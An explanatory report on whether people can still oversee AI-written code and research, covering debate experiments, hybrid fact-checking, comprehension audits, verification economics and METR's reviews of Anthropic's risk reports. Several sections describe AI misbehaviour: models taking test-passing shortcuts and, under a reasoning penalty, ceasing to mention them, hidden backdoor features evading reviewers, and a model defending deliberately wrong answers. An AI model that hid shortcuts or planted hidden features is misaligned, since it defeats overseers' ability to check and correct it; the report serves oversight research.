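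The 10 percent for Backdoor Code comes from extending lines fitted to the results. In the actual games, even the strongest attackers didn't win significantly more than half the time against the weakest overseers. The programs were also short, and Engels and colleagues say the hidden behaviour was often obvious to people. These percentages are evidence that the advantage can shift as models improve, and that the direction of the shift depends on the task, but they don't measure the chance of catching a real attack.

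The encouraging result for Debate is also in some doubt. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that the questions did not get harder as the judges improved. Better judges may have known more of the answers without being any better at evaluating the arguments.

### People who check an AI system's answers

Recchia and colleagues tested how well people judge an AI model's answers when they know it is usually right. In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about medicine, two areas of law, and grammar in Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed first, then discussed the question with an AI model that was right 75 percent of the time when asked directly.

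The discussion raised participants' accuracy from about 55 percent to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent by accepting the model's answer every time.

Half of the participants had also read an AI model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They scored 73 percent, and the others 69 percent. This overall difference could have been due to chance, but the arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most.

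In the second experiment, which gave people a better chance, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 such questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer first, and the researchers told them it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." Half also got a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4. The freelancers with the list scored 73 percent, and those without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 75 percent.

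People were more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues think this was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what you already believe. If a wrong answer contains five claims and four are true, a person who confirms those four may become more convinced that the answer is right. Offering some of the freelancers a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this.

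Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, while two scored 58 percent or less. With only ten people, the wider spread could be chance. We would also expect it if seeing the answers first pulled almost everyone towards GPT-4's own score, including people who would have done better without seeing them.

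These results make it less encouraging that people with an AI assistant beat the assistant alone in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly when they had longer conversations with the assistant. Some people may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the assistant's answers to the rest. This works as long as people know things the assistant doesn't, but it isn't much use for checking a system that knows more than they do about everything.

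### Giving people the cases an AI system is unsure about

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind got better results by using people only where the AI model was likely to be wrong. They started with 1,918 sentences that careful human raters had already checked for accuracy. Other people, recruited online and without special fact-checking skills, judged the same sentences. They were right 75.1 percent of the time individually and 80.6 percent of the time by majority vote. The AI model was right 87.7 percent of the time.

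Jain and colleagues measured the model's confidence by how many of its 50 runs agreed. On 280 sentences, its confidence was 62 percent or lower. The model judged only 60.5 percent of these correctly, while people judged 71.3 percent correctly. The researchers therefore used people's verdicts for the 280 sentences and the model's for the rest.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy | Mistakes in 1,918 |
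|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 372 |
| AI model | 87.7% | 236 |
| AI model, with people judging the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% | 205 |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the model had found | 91.3% | 167 |

The 280 sentences are about 15 percent of the total, and the ten engineers can read the same share of their code. Human review of a well-chosen 15 percent can evidently be worthwhile even when the AI model is better overall. It helps because people and the model find different sentences difficult, which illustrates the value of an independent reviewer.

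But the model had also made about 125 mistakes among the sentences it was confident about, and nobody checked those sentences. These mistakes were three quarters of the ones remaining at the end. An AI system that was hiding something would presumably report high confidence too, so a person might never see the part of the code that mattered.

Jain and colleagues also tested what to show raters. Those who saw the model's full reasoning and its verdict were right 86 percent of the time when the verdict was correct, compared with 71 percent for people without help. But they did worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall.

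Other raters saw only the web pages the model had found and the passages it had selected. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 79 percent when the model was right and didn't fall when it was wrong. A third group saw two opposing arguments, as in a debate without replies. This neither helped nor hurt them, perhaps because they ignored the arguments.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with people from the same pool, who by then had more practice, seeing the evidence no longer improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the model's verdict and confidence reduced it. Some of the rise from 89.3 to 91.3 percent may also have come from practice, since the raters who saw the evidence worked later. In the repeat, dividing the sentences between people and the model still helped, with a combined accuracy of 90.3 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for unaided raters across all the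 sentences.

Checking a fact online is much easier than checking a chip, and the model in this study wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Still, both experiments suggest that the pump's engineers should be careful about reading an AI reviewer's verdict before forming their own. They would probably do better to ask which lines it found suspicious, then check those lines themselves.

### Can people trust what an AI system writes about its own work?

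Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. People or other AI systems can read this reasoning to check whether a model solved a problem properly or took a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't do what was asked. This is often quicker than examining the work itself, but it depends on the shortcut appearing in the reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which training made a model mention shortcuts less often. A small training run, separate from any model Google has released, penalised the model for shortcuts it discussed openly in its reasoning. By the end, terms related to shortcuts appeared 61 percent less often. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results.

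Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions had increased by 26 percent, though anyone who read only its reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned had risen from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459.

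In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The model didn't need to plan to deceive people, since training had rewarded it for leaving those mentions out.

Even after the penalty, the model mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning would have been a useful way to catch them, but it couldn't show that there were no others. Companies may also not know how much control a model has over what it writes. Cheng notes that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for this ability didn't exist yet.

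The pump's engineers could still ask the AI system to explain its blueprint. Suppose it replies that only 40 lines of the code can start the motor. They can use formal verification to check whether anything else in the design can start it, so they don't have to trust the answer. If the system replies that the blueprint contains no hidden features, the answer doesn't help them, because it gives them nothing specific to check.

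## Do people need to understand the work they approve?

With a proof, the infusion pump's engineers can confirm that only certain lines of a blueprint can start the motor, without knowing how those lines work. Mathematicians did much the same in November 2026, when they accepted a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis before they could follow it. But the engineers would be approving a design they couldn't explain, and Bodkin and colleagues consider such approval meaningless.

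Some people at AI companies already seem to be approving work they don't fully understand. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that AI models carry out. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said staff have no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read another's output, and that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". An Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These three remarks don't show how common the experience is, but they are consistent with the fall in review comments on public code.

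### Operators who only watch

The worry is much older than AI coding tools. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge looked at industrial plants and aircraft where machines did most of the controlling. Designers automated the work because they considered people unreliable, but they left people the tasks they couldn't automate, which usually included taking over when something went wrong.

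An operator has to know the process well to take over, and people learn a process by running it. Someone who ran a plant by hand for ten years and then watches a computer run it will slowly lose the skill, and a new operator may never acquire it. Bainbridge thought the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once worked manually. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

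Bainbridge also saw that an operator can't check a computer's decisions as they happen if the computer decides faster and uses more information than the operator can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Suppose hospitals have used the pump for five years when one of them reports that the motor sometimes runs a second too long. The engineers' proofs won't help if the cause is something the proofs didn't cover, such as an ageing part. Engineers who understood the blueprint would know where to look, but those who didn't would have to ask the AI system and hope it was right.

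Engineers often have more time than a plant operator, who may have only minutes to act, because they can take a faulty product out of use and spend weeks learning how it works. Bainbridge's argument is strongest when people must fix a system while it is running, and weaker when the work can wait.

### What 52 developers learned in an hour

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less about code when AI helps them write it. They gave 52 developers two short tasks using Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the complete solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

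The developers with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been chance. The largest difference in scores was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, an important skill for anyone who reviews an AI system's code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one) and had to resolve them alone.

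But the developers used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
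| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked for explanations scored about as well as those who worked without AI. Asking questions may prevent the harm, but the researchers randomly assigned only whether people had the assistant. The developers chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with. The groups are also very small.

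The experiment lasted about an hour and paid a flat fee, so participants had less reason to learn Trio than they would have had in a job. On the other hand, the assistant was a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with coding agents, which leave the user less to do.

The experiment was about people failing to gain skills, while Bainbridge was also concerned with people losing skills they already have. A failure to gain skills could take years to show up. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) points out that AI systems now do the routine work through which junior developers used to become senior ones. A junior who learns too little in 2025 wouldn't normally take on senior design work until 2030 to 2035, so a company could run short of competent reviewers long after it had saved money on training them.

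Nobody has shown that this is happening across the profession. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing data can't settle the matter because AI companies' usage records show what people do with AI, not what they could do without it. Some developers report the opposite. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and about 37 percent described taking on work that had been beyond them. They also described learning new skills with AI, but that is their own impression.

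Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site and compared them with the entrants to two contests that forbid AI and supervise contestants in person. Yao interprets the results to mean that some people use AI to practise more effectively and others use it to avoid practising. Both groups can produce the same work with AI, so an employer can't tell them apart from the finished work. The supervised contests help to distinguish them.

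### The least an overseer has to know

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the cognitive integrity threshold as the least a person in a given job must understand about the work to oversee an AI system that does it. People below the threshold can still click "approve", but Lin and colleagues call this "empty oversight".

They say an overseer must be able to do three things, and that being good at one doesn't make up for lacking another:

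- **Verification:** find contradictions and unsupported steps in the AI system's output, even if it reads well.
- **Reconstruction:** work out the reasoning behind the output when something fails, without a summary from the AI system.
- **Boundary awareness:** recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stop the work or refer it to someone else.

This requires less than being able to do the job by hand. A developer can forget a programming language's exact grammar and still meet the threshold, as long as they know what must always be true of the program and how it could fail. Lin and colleagues would test this by having the developer work without AI, for example to diagnose a planted bug. A manager could do the same with the pump by adding a fault to a copy of the blueprint and giving the six engineers a day to find out why the motor won't stop.

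Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly instead of declining gradually. As long as the AI system works, nobody notices that its overseers have stopped following what it does. Then something unusual happens and they can't respond. This is plausible, but the collapse could seem sudden even if there were no real threshold. The overseers' understanding could fade a little each month, and the loss would still look sudden if the first serious test came after five years.

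*Position* is an argument and contains no new data. It doesn't say how much a pump engineer or a doctor has to know, so each institution would have to decide that for itself. If people can't reach the required level, Lin and colleagues say the institution should change how those people work with the AI system, limit what the system does alone, or give the responsibility to people who can carry it. Until then, they think the blame for a failure belongs with those who set up the arrangement, and not with, for example, an engineer who had a day to approve 100,000 lines.

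### Accepting an answer by asking the right questions

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe how someone could rely on an AI system's claim without being able to follow the whole argument for it. The person asks for one detail at a time and checks it. Each passed check counts as evidence, and the person accepts the claim once there is enough.

In their example, an AI system has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists everything that must hold, such as "Lee's two sessions don't overlap". They pick one requirement at random, ask the system for the relevant entries, and compare these with the original records. If even one of J requirements fails, a random pick finds it with a probability of at least 1/J. The organiser may also make mistakes. If they carry out a check correctly with probability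 c, then:

chance that a faulty schedule passes n checks ≤ (1 − c/J)ⁿ

For 100 requirements and an organiser who is right 90 percent of the time, this chance takes 332 checks to fall to 5 percent. The organiser would do better to go through the whole list twice. That takes 200 checks, and the chance of missing a conflict both times is 1 percent if the two mistakes are independent.

Random questions are much more useful when one mistake affects many of the possible answers. Suppose an AI system claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers, A and B, to get a third, C. The checker picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so five checks reduce the chance of accepting a wrong C to about 3 percent. For tables with 100 rows and 100 columns, the ordinary method takes a million multiplications,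 while each check takes about 30,000.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person might be safer doing five of these small checks than repeating the whole multiplication, because people make more mistakes in long tasks. But they assumed the error rates, and nobody has tested whether people can do the checks reliably.

The mathematical guarantee also has strict conditions. The claim must be definitely true or false and must stay the same throughout. A false claim must have a known minimum chance of failing each check, however the AI system answers. The person's error rate must have a known upper limit, even if the system presents its evidence confusingly. Zhang and colleagues say that questions about how a program behaves on every input may not meet these conditions. Whether the pump's chip has a hidden feature is such a question, because the engineers have no complete list of the things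 the chip shouldn't do.

Asking good questions also takes some knowledge. Zhang and colleagues had one AI model question another, although without the fixed checks that their guarantee requires. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 6 to 9 percent of those answers. On a harder exam, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32 percent of its wrong first answers unchanged and only 25 percent of its right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have challenged only the points it partly understood.

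### Checking the decisions behind the code

In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) proposes that people stop trying to understand each change and concentrate on the decisions and contracts behind the code. A decision is a choice recorded with its reasons, such as not storing prices on customers' devices. A contract is an agreement between two parts of a program, for instance that the times one part sends to the other will be measured in seconds. Decisions and contracts last longer than changes, and a project has far fewer of them.

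An AI agent asked to make a shop's website faster might start storing prices on customers' devices. The change could pass every test and look sensible to a reviewer who didn't know the company had once rejected the idea. Gholinejad wants an automatic check, or gate, to compare every change with the company's recorded decisions. The gate would find the contradiction, and a person would then reject the change or replace the old decision.

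Gholinejad uses a simple model to argue that reading can't do this job once AI systems produce more than people can review. Some changes rely on information that has gone out of date since anyone last checked it. The number of these that escape review each day is:

escaping changes = r × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ) × (1 − ρd)

Here r is the number of changes a day, k is the number of pieces of information each change relies on, and s is the chance that any one piece is out of date. ρ is the share of changes that people review, and d is the chance that a reviewer catches the problem.

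Take Gholinejad's illustrative values of 5 for k, 5 percent for s and 80 percent for d, and suppose people can review 100 changes a day. If the AI system makes 100, about 23 rely on something out of date and between four and five escape. If it makes 800, people can review only an eighth of them and about 163 escape. Output has grown eightfold and the number of escaping changes 36-fold. A gate that checked all 800 and caught 90 percent of the problems would let through about 18. (Not all of these changes would be wrong, because old information may still be true.)

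The gate depends on accurate records. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular projects on GitHub and found that 220 had files of instructions for AI agents. In the typical file that named locations within its project, 9.5 to 22 percent of those locations didn't exist, depending on the counting method. Missing locations suggest that people don't keep such files up to date, though they don't prove that the instructions are wrong. Gholinejad proposes linking each record to its sources and checking at the start of every working session whether the sources have changed. People would still have to approve every change to the records.

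Gholinejad built a tool for this, OSTEON, but reports no measured effect. In its first version, the gate is a procedure that an AI agent carries out, so people would also have to trust the agent to do it properly. OSTEON's own development history contains no decision records.

Under this plan, people would still need to understand the decisions. Nobody can sensibly approve "the motor stops at the set dose" without knowing whether the dose means the amount that leaves the pump or the amount that reaches the patient. A gate can also only find conflicts with what people have written down. If the pump's chip has a forgotten test command that no record mentions, the gate can't find it unless the engineers have also recorded that the chip must accept only commands on a list.

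### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly. Regulators already certify the knowledge of nuclear plant operators, but those operators run machines whose principles are well understood. A comprehension audit would examine the people responsible for a "contribution", meaning a piece of AI research. A contribution might be one experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and it could include hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it, even if AI did nearly everything.

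The auditors would preferably come from outside the company but work inside it for months, with access to its code and documents. They would have time to audit only a limited number of contributions, which they could choose by importance, by warning signs such as very little human review, or at random. Bodkin and colleagues want at least some to be chosen at random, so that the results show trends.

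The auditors first study the contribution without telling the people responsible for it. They may decide that an audit isn't necessary and explain why in a short report, unless they drew the contribution at random. If they go ahead with the audit, they call a meeting at short notice so that the team has no time to learn what it should already know.

The meeting is an oral examination that may last up to 90 minutes. The team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed along the way. They can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer questions. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work. At least one team member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The auditors expect thorough knowledge of the design, the code and the process, and good familiarity with the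 results.

| Outcome | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team understands every part the auditors examined well enough | Work continues, perhaps with suggestions |
| Conditional pass | The team has gaps in a less important part, or lost knowledge when someone left | A manager must close the gaps by a deadline |
| Failure | The team has one critical gap, or understands an important part poorly | The team stops work on the contribution, and the company pauses any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem |
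| Unable to assess | The meeting didn't take place in time | The same restrictions apply until it does |

If a department fails repeatedly, the company must suspend that department's permission to release anything and withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases. In one, a team describes its system's overall design well but fails when a follow-up question reveals that nobody understands an important detail. In the other, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline passes because it can explain the shortcut and what it put off. Because the audit tests understanding, a team can pass with a design the auditors dislike.

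### Objections to the audits

Nobody fully understands modern AI models, including the people who build them. Bodkin and colleagues say the audits only require a team to explain how it trained a model and what it measured, not why the model's internal workings produce a particular answer. This makes the audits feasible, but a team could pass without being able to say why its model behaves dangerously.

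Teams might also cram for the audits. To counter this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on the short notice, follow-up questions, and a promise that nobody will suffer personally for a poor result. The promise is also meant to address the worry that companies would use the audits to blame individual engineers for systems no one could have followed. A team that crammed successfully would at least understand its work afterwards, but the audit would overstate what the team knew when it approved the work.

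The auditors' independence is a harder problem. There are only a few leading AI companies, so an auditing firm that gives one of them a failing result risks losing a large part of its business. Bodkin and colleagues suggest outside supervision of the auditors. Their strongest remedy is compulsory audits in which the company can't choose its auditor, though they acknowledge that auditors currently depend on companies taking part voluntarily.

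Some researchers would have AI systems check each other instead of requiring people to understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this to be safe, and that people should keep overseeing AI research until somebody does. Their demand for proof is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that an engineer who passes an oral examination will catch dangerous mistakes more often than an AI reviewer.

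No AI laboratory has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with two auditors and at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of staff time. They admit that if the pilot found no gaps, either the staff understood their work or the audits failed to detect the gaps. The pilot could still show whether two auditors give the same team the same grade.

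### What a random sample can find

Suppose a share f of a company's contributions would fail an audit. If the auditors pick one at random, the chance that it passes is 1 − f. The chance that n random contributions all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ, so:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent would fail, 14 audits have about an even chance of finding a failure, and 45 have about a 90 percent chance. If a quarter would fail, nine audits are enough for a 90 percent chance. At the pilot's pace of about two audits a week, nine audits take about a month and 45 take more than five months.

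These figures assume that the auditors always recognise poor understanding. If they recognise it only 80 percent of the time, a true rate of 5 percent looks like 4 percent, and they need 57 audits instead of 45.

A clean audit record can also leave many failures undetected. If all 45 audited contributions pass, the auditors can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent of all contributions would fail. But at a company with 10,000 contributions, a 4 percent failure rate would still mean 400 that nobody properly understands.

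Now suppose that only one of the 10,000 contributions is flawed. If the auditors examine 100 at random, there is a 1 percent chance that they even look at the flawed one. For a 90 percent chance, they would have to examine 9,000. Random audits can therefore reveal that a company habitually approves work it doesn't understand, but they are almost useless for finding one hidden feature.

The auditors could improve their chances by choosing the work that could do the most harm. With the pump, they would start with the code that controls the motor. Even then, the engineers might pass by explaining everything they knew about that code, because they wouldn't know about a hidden feature. The auditors would have to ask how the engineers know that nothing else in the design can start the motor. The engineers could answer by showing a proof, but if they had only read the code, they would have to admit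 that they weren't sure.

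## Will organisations keep human review when it slows them down?

Even if the six engineers know how to check the infusion pump's chip, their employer has to pay for their time. Suppose reading all the code takes 500 hours at $100 an hour, or $50,000, and there is a 1 percent chance that the blueprint contains a flaw that would injure patients. Such a flaw would cost the supplier $2 million in recalls and lost sales, and patients and hospitals another $20 million.

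The supplier saves $50,000 by skipping the review and takes on an expected loss of $20,000, so skipping it pays. But the total expected loss to everyone is $220,000, and the review would be worth its price even if it caught only half of such flaws. If the law made the supplier compensate the patients and hospitals, it would have a reason to pay for the review.

### When making is cheap and checking is expensive

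Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around this problem. In its simpler version, every task has two costs:

cost of automating = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power

cost of checking = wage × time until a mistake shows ÷ checker's experience

Companies automate a task if AI can do it for less than a person's wage. They can afford to have a person check it if checking costs less than they are willing to spend. This gives four kinds of work:

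| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **People are cheaper** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Checking costs more when mistakes take longer to show, because the person who vouches for the work remains responsible until then. Suppose an expert costs $1,000 a day and the company will spend up to $10,000 on checking. If mistakes show within five days, checking costs $5,000, which is within the limit. If they take five years, or about 1,250 working days, it costs $1.25 million, which is far above it. An expert with twice the experience would halve the cost at the same daily rate, but would raise it by 50% at three times the rate.

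Catalini and colleagues expect computing power to grow much faster than people's time and experience. Suppose AI can cheaply do the easiest half of a company's tasks, and people can check the easiest 40 percent of all the tasks. A fifth of the AI's work then goes unchecked. If computing power doubles, AI can cheaply do all the tasks, and 60 percent of its work goes unchecked even though the company checks as much as before.

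How much harm this does depends on how often the unchecked work is bad:

harmful unchecked work = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share checked) × amount of AI work

Alignment here is a number from 0 to 1 for how closely AI systems do what people intend. The ten software engineers whose AI systems write 40,000 lines a day can read 15 percent of them. They would accept about 340 bad lines a day unread if alignment were 0.99, and 34 if it were 0.999. More reliable AI systems could therefore reduce the harm even while the unchecked share grew.

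Catalini and colleagues expect alignment to get worse instead, because nobody corrects AI systems on work that nobody checks. In their equations, it eventually settles at:

alignment = oversight effort ÷ (oversight effort + drift)

In a model by Catalini and colleagues, drift grows with the gap between what AI can do and what people can check. If oversight effort is nine times as large as drift, alignment settles at 90 percent. If the gap then doubles and oversight effort stays the same, alignment falls to about 82 percent. Catalini and colleagues assume this relationship and don't estimate it from data, so the model is better for seeing how the problem could develop than for predicting how bad it will get.

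The claim that checking will remain scarce is partly true by definition. In the model, any check a machine can do, such as an automatic software test, is part of producing the work, and "verification" means only the checking left for people. Better tools can still make that checking easier by revealing mistakes sooner. A fault in a hospital pump might take five years to show in use, but a failed attempt to prove that the pump works correctly could reveal it in an afternoon.

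People who can do the remaining checks may also become harder to find. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, so fewer people are gaining the experience that checking requires. They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which an expert's corrections to an AI system's work become training data that helps the next system do without the expert. Experts still have a reason to accept the work, because if one refuses, another will take the money.

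### Making somebody pay for mistakes

If customers will pay more for work that somebody guarantees, companies can make money from checking it. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini predicts that the companies that profit will be those that understand the risks of AI output and can insure against them. A hospital might pay more for a pump whose maker promised to pay for any harm its chip caused, and the maker's insurer would then want to see the proofs that the chip works correctly.

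Catalini doubts that rules limiting AI to an assisting role would survive competition, and prefers to change what companies gain from skipping checks. Liability is one way to do this, and there is some evidence that accountability affects individuals too. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

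However, liability only works if the company can pay. A startup with $1 million can't lose $20 million, so it has less reason to prevent a loss that large unless the law also makes it buy insurance. And if a mistake takes five years to show, the managers who skipped the check may have left by then.

### Supervising by exception

Anthropic's engineers are moving towards a system in which people mainly review the cases that automatic checks flag. Boris Cherny said in July 2026 that the company was pushing towards the fourth of his steps of AI adoption, in which Claude itself starts most of the agents. Hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception".

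Organisations need far fewer reviewers if people look only at the tasks that an automatic check flags. Suppose 1,000 agents each complete 20 tasks a day, and a person needs ten minutes to review one task. Reviewing all 20,000 would take more than 400 people working eight hours a day. If the automatic check flags 1 percent, five people can review everything it flags. But if 100 of the tasks are seriously wrong and the check flags 80 of them, nobody reviews the other 20. The reviewers won't learn about these from the flagged tasks, so the company would also have to sample the unflagged ones.

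The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026) reports that from 14 August, Anthropic's Claude Code would by default stop asking most subscribers for permission before every action. Instead, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, would approve most of them. This may not weaken oversight much if people were already clicking "yes" out of habit. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to developing software with AI, still tells companies to keep people involved, but warns that controls designed for people doing every step no longer fit.

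Anthropic reported that as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development work. The company used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, on which "leads" means that the AI system completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can meet this definition by approving work they don't understand.

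The case for handing more work to Claude is that it needs less help. Anthropic says its staff corrected Claude or took over from it less and less often over the year to June 2026. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May. But another copy of Claude judged whether the sessions had succeeded, and fewer corrections could also mean that people were paying less attention.

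Anthropic also tested whether Claude could take over some of the judgment that people still provide. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models what they would do next. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51 percent of the time, and those of the best April 2026 model 64 percent of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a fair comparison, because it chose moments when the researcher had done badly. The improvement between models is more informative, and suggests that the company will be tempted to hand over these decisions too.

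### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

If Anthropic's staff check less of the work, outsiders need another reason to believe it is safe. The company publishes reports on the risks from its models, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of the reports' claims.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR considered the survey too small and too vague to show much. It based its own agreement mainly on later evidence, including its own tests, that the model couldn't do such research by itself.

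In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those with aims people didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

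A model that can't carry out a harmful plan is safe even if nobody watches it, but a more capable successor might not be. Low risk is therefore much less reassuring when it depends on a model's limitations than when it comes from good oversight. Anthropic's monitoring would have to improve along with the models. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples left out of the public report.

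Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. METR has since gained much better access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team. Anthropic gave them computers and desks, and can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

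Anthropic can still remove confidential information from what METR publishes. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but without the evidence the public has to trust METR's judgment, much as METR once had to trust Anthropic's.

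With this access, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concludes that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A threshold is of limited use if experts with access to the company's data can't tell whether a model has crossed it. Bodkin and colleagues describe a survey of 25 AI researchers, some of whom doubted that anyone could define a useful limit. One said that the more concrete a limit becomes, the less it relates to the danger people worry about.

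### Should a person have to approve?

A company that keeps slow human checks may worry about losing to one that doesn't. Anthropic makes this argument about pausing AI development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company thinks a pause by one laboratory would only change which laboratory leads, so it wants a way for laboratories in several countries to slow down together and verify that the others are doing so. A shared rule on human approval could work the same way, since a laboratory that followed it wouldn't fall behind others that did too.

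In Beijing in 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists from China and Western countries, issued a consensus statement that would require "explicit human approval and assistance" whenever an AI system copies or improves itself. This would forbid a fully automatic cycle in which each AI system builds the next, but it might still allow one in which a person spends five seconds approving each new system. Bodkin and colleagues interpret the statement as requiring people to understand what they approve, which would slow research much more than a quick approval.

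Some researchers want to automate the whole process. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Lu and colleagues, which sets out a programme for AI research without human inspection, and a startup called Recursive, which aims to build AI systems that improve themselves. Recursive describes using automatic reviews to catch systems that cheat on their objectives. Like Lu and colleagues, it acknowledges that making such research safe is an unsolved problem.

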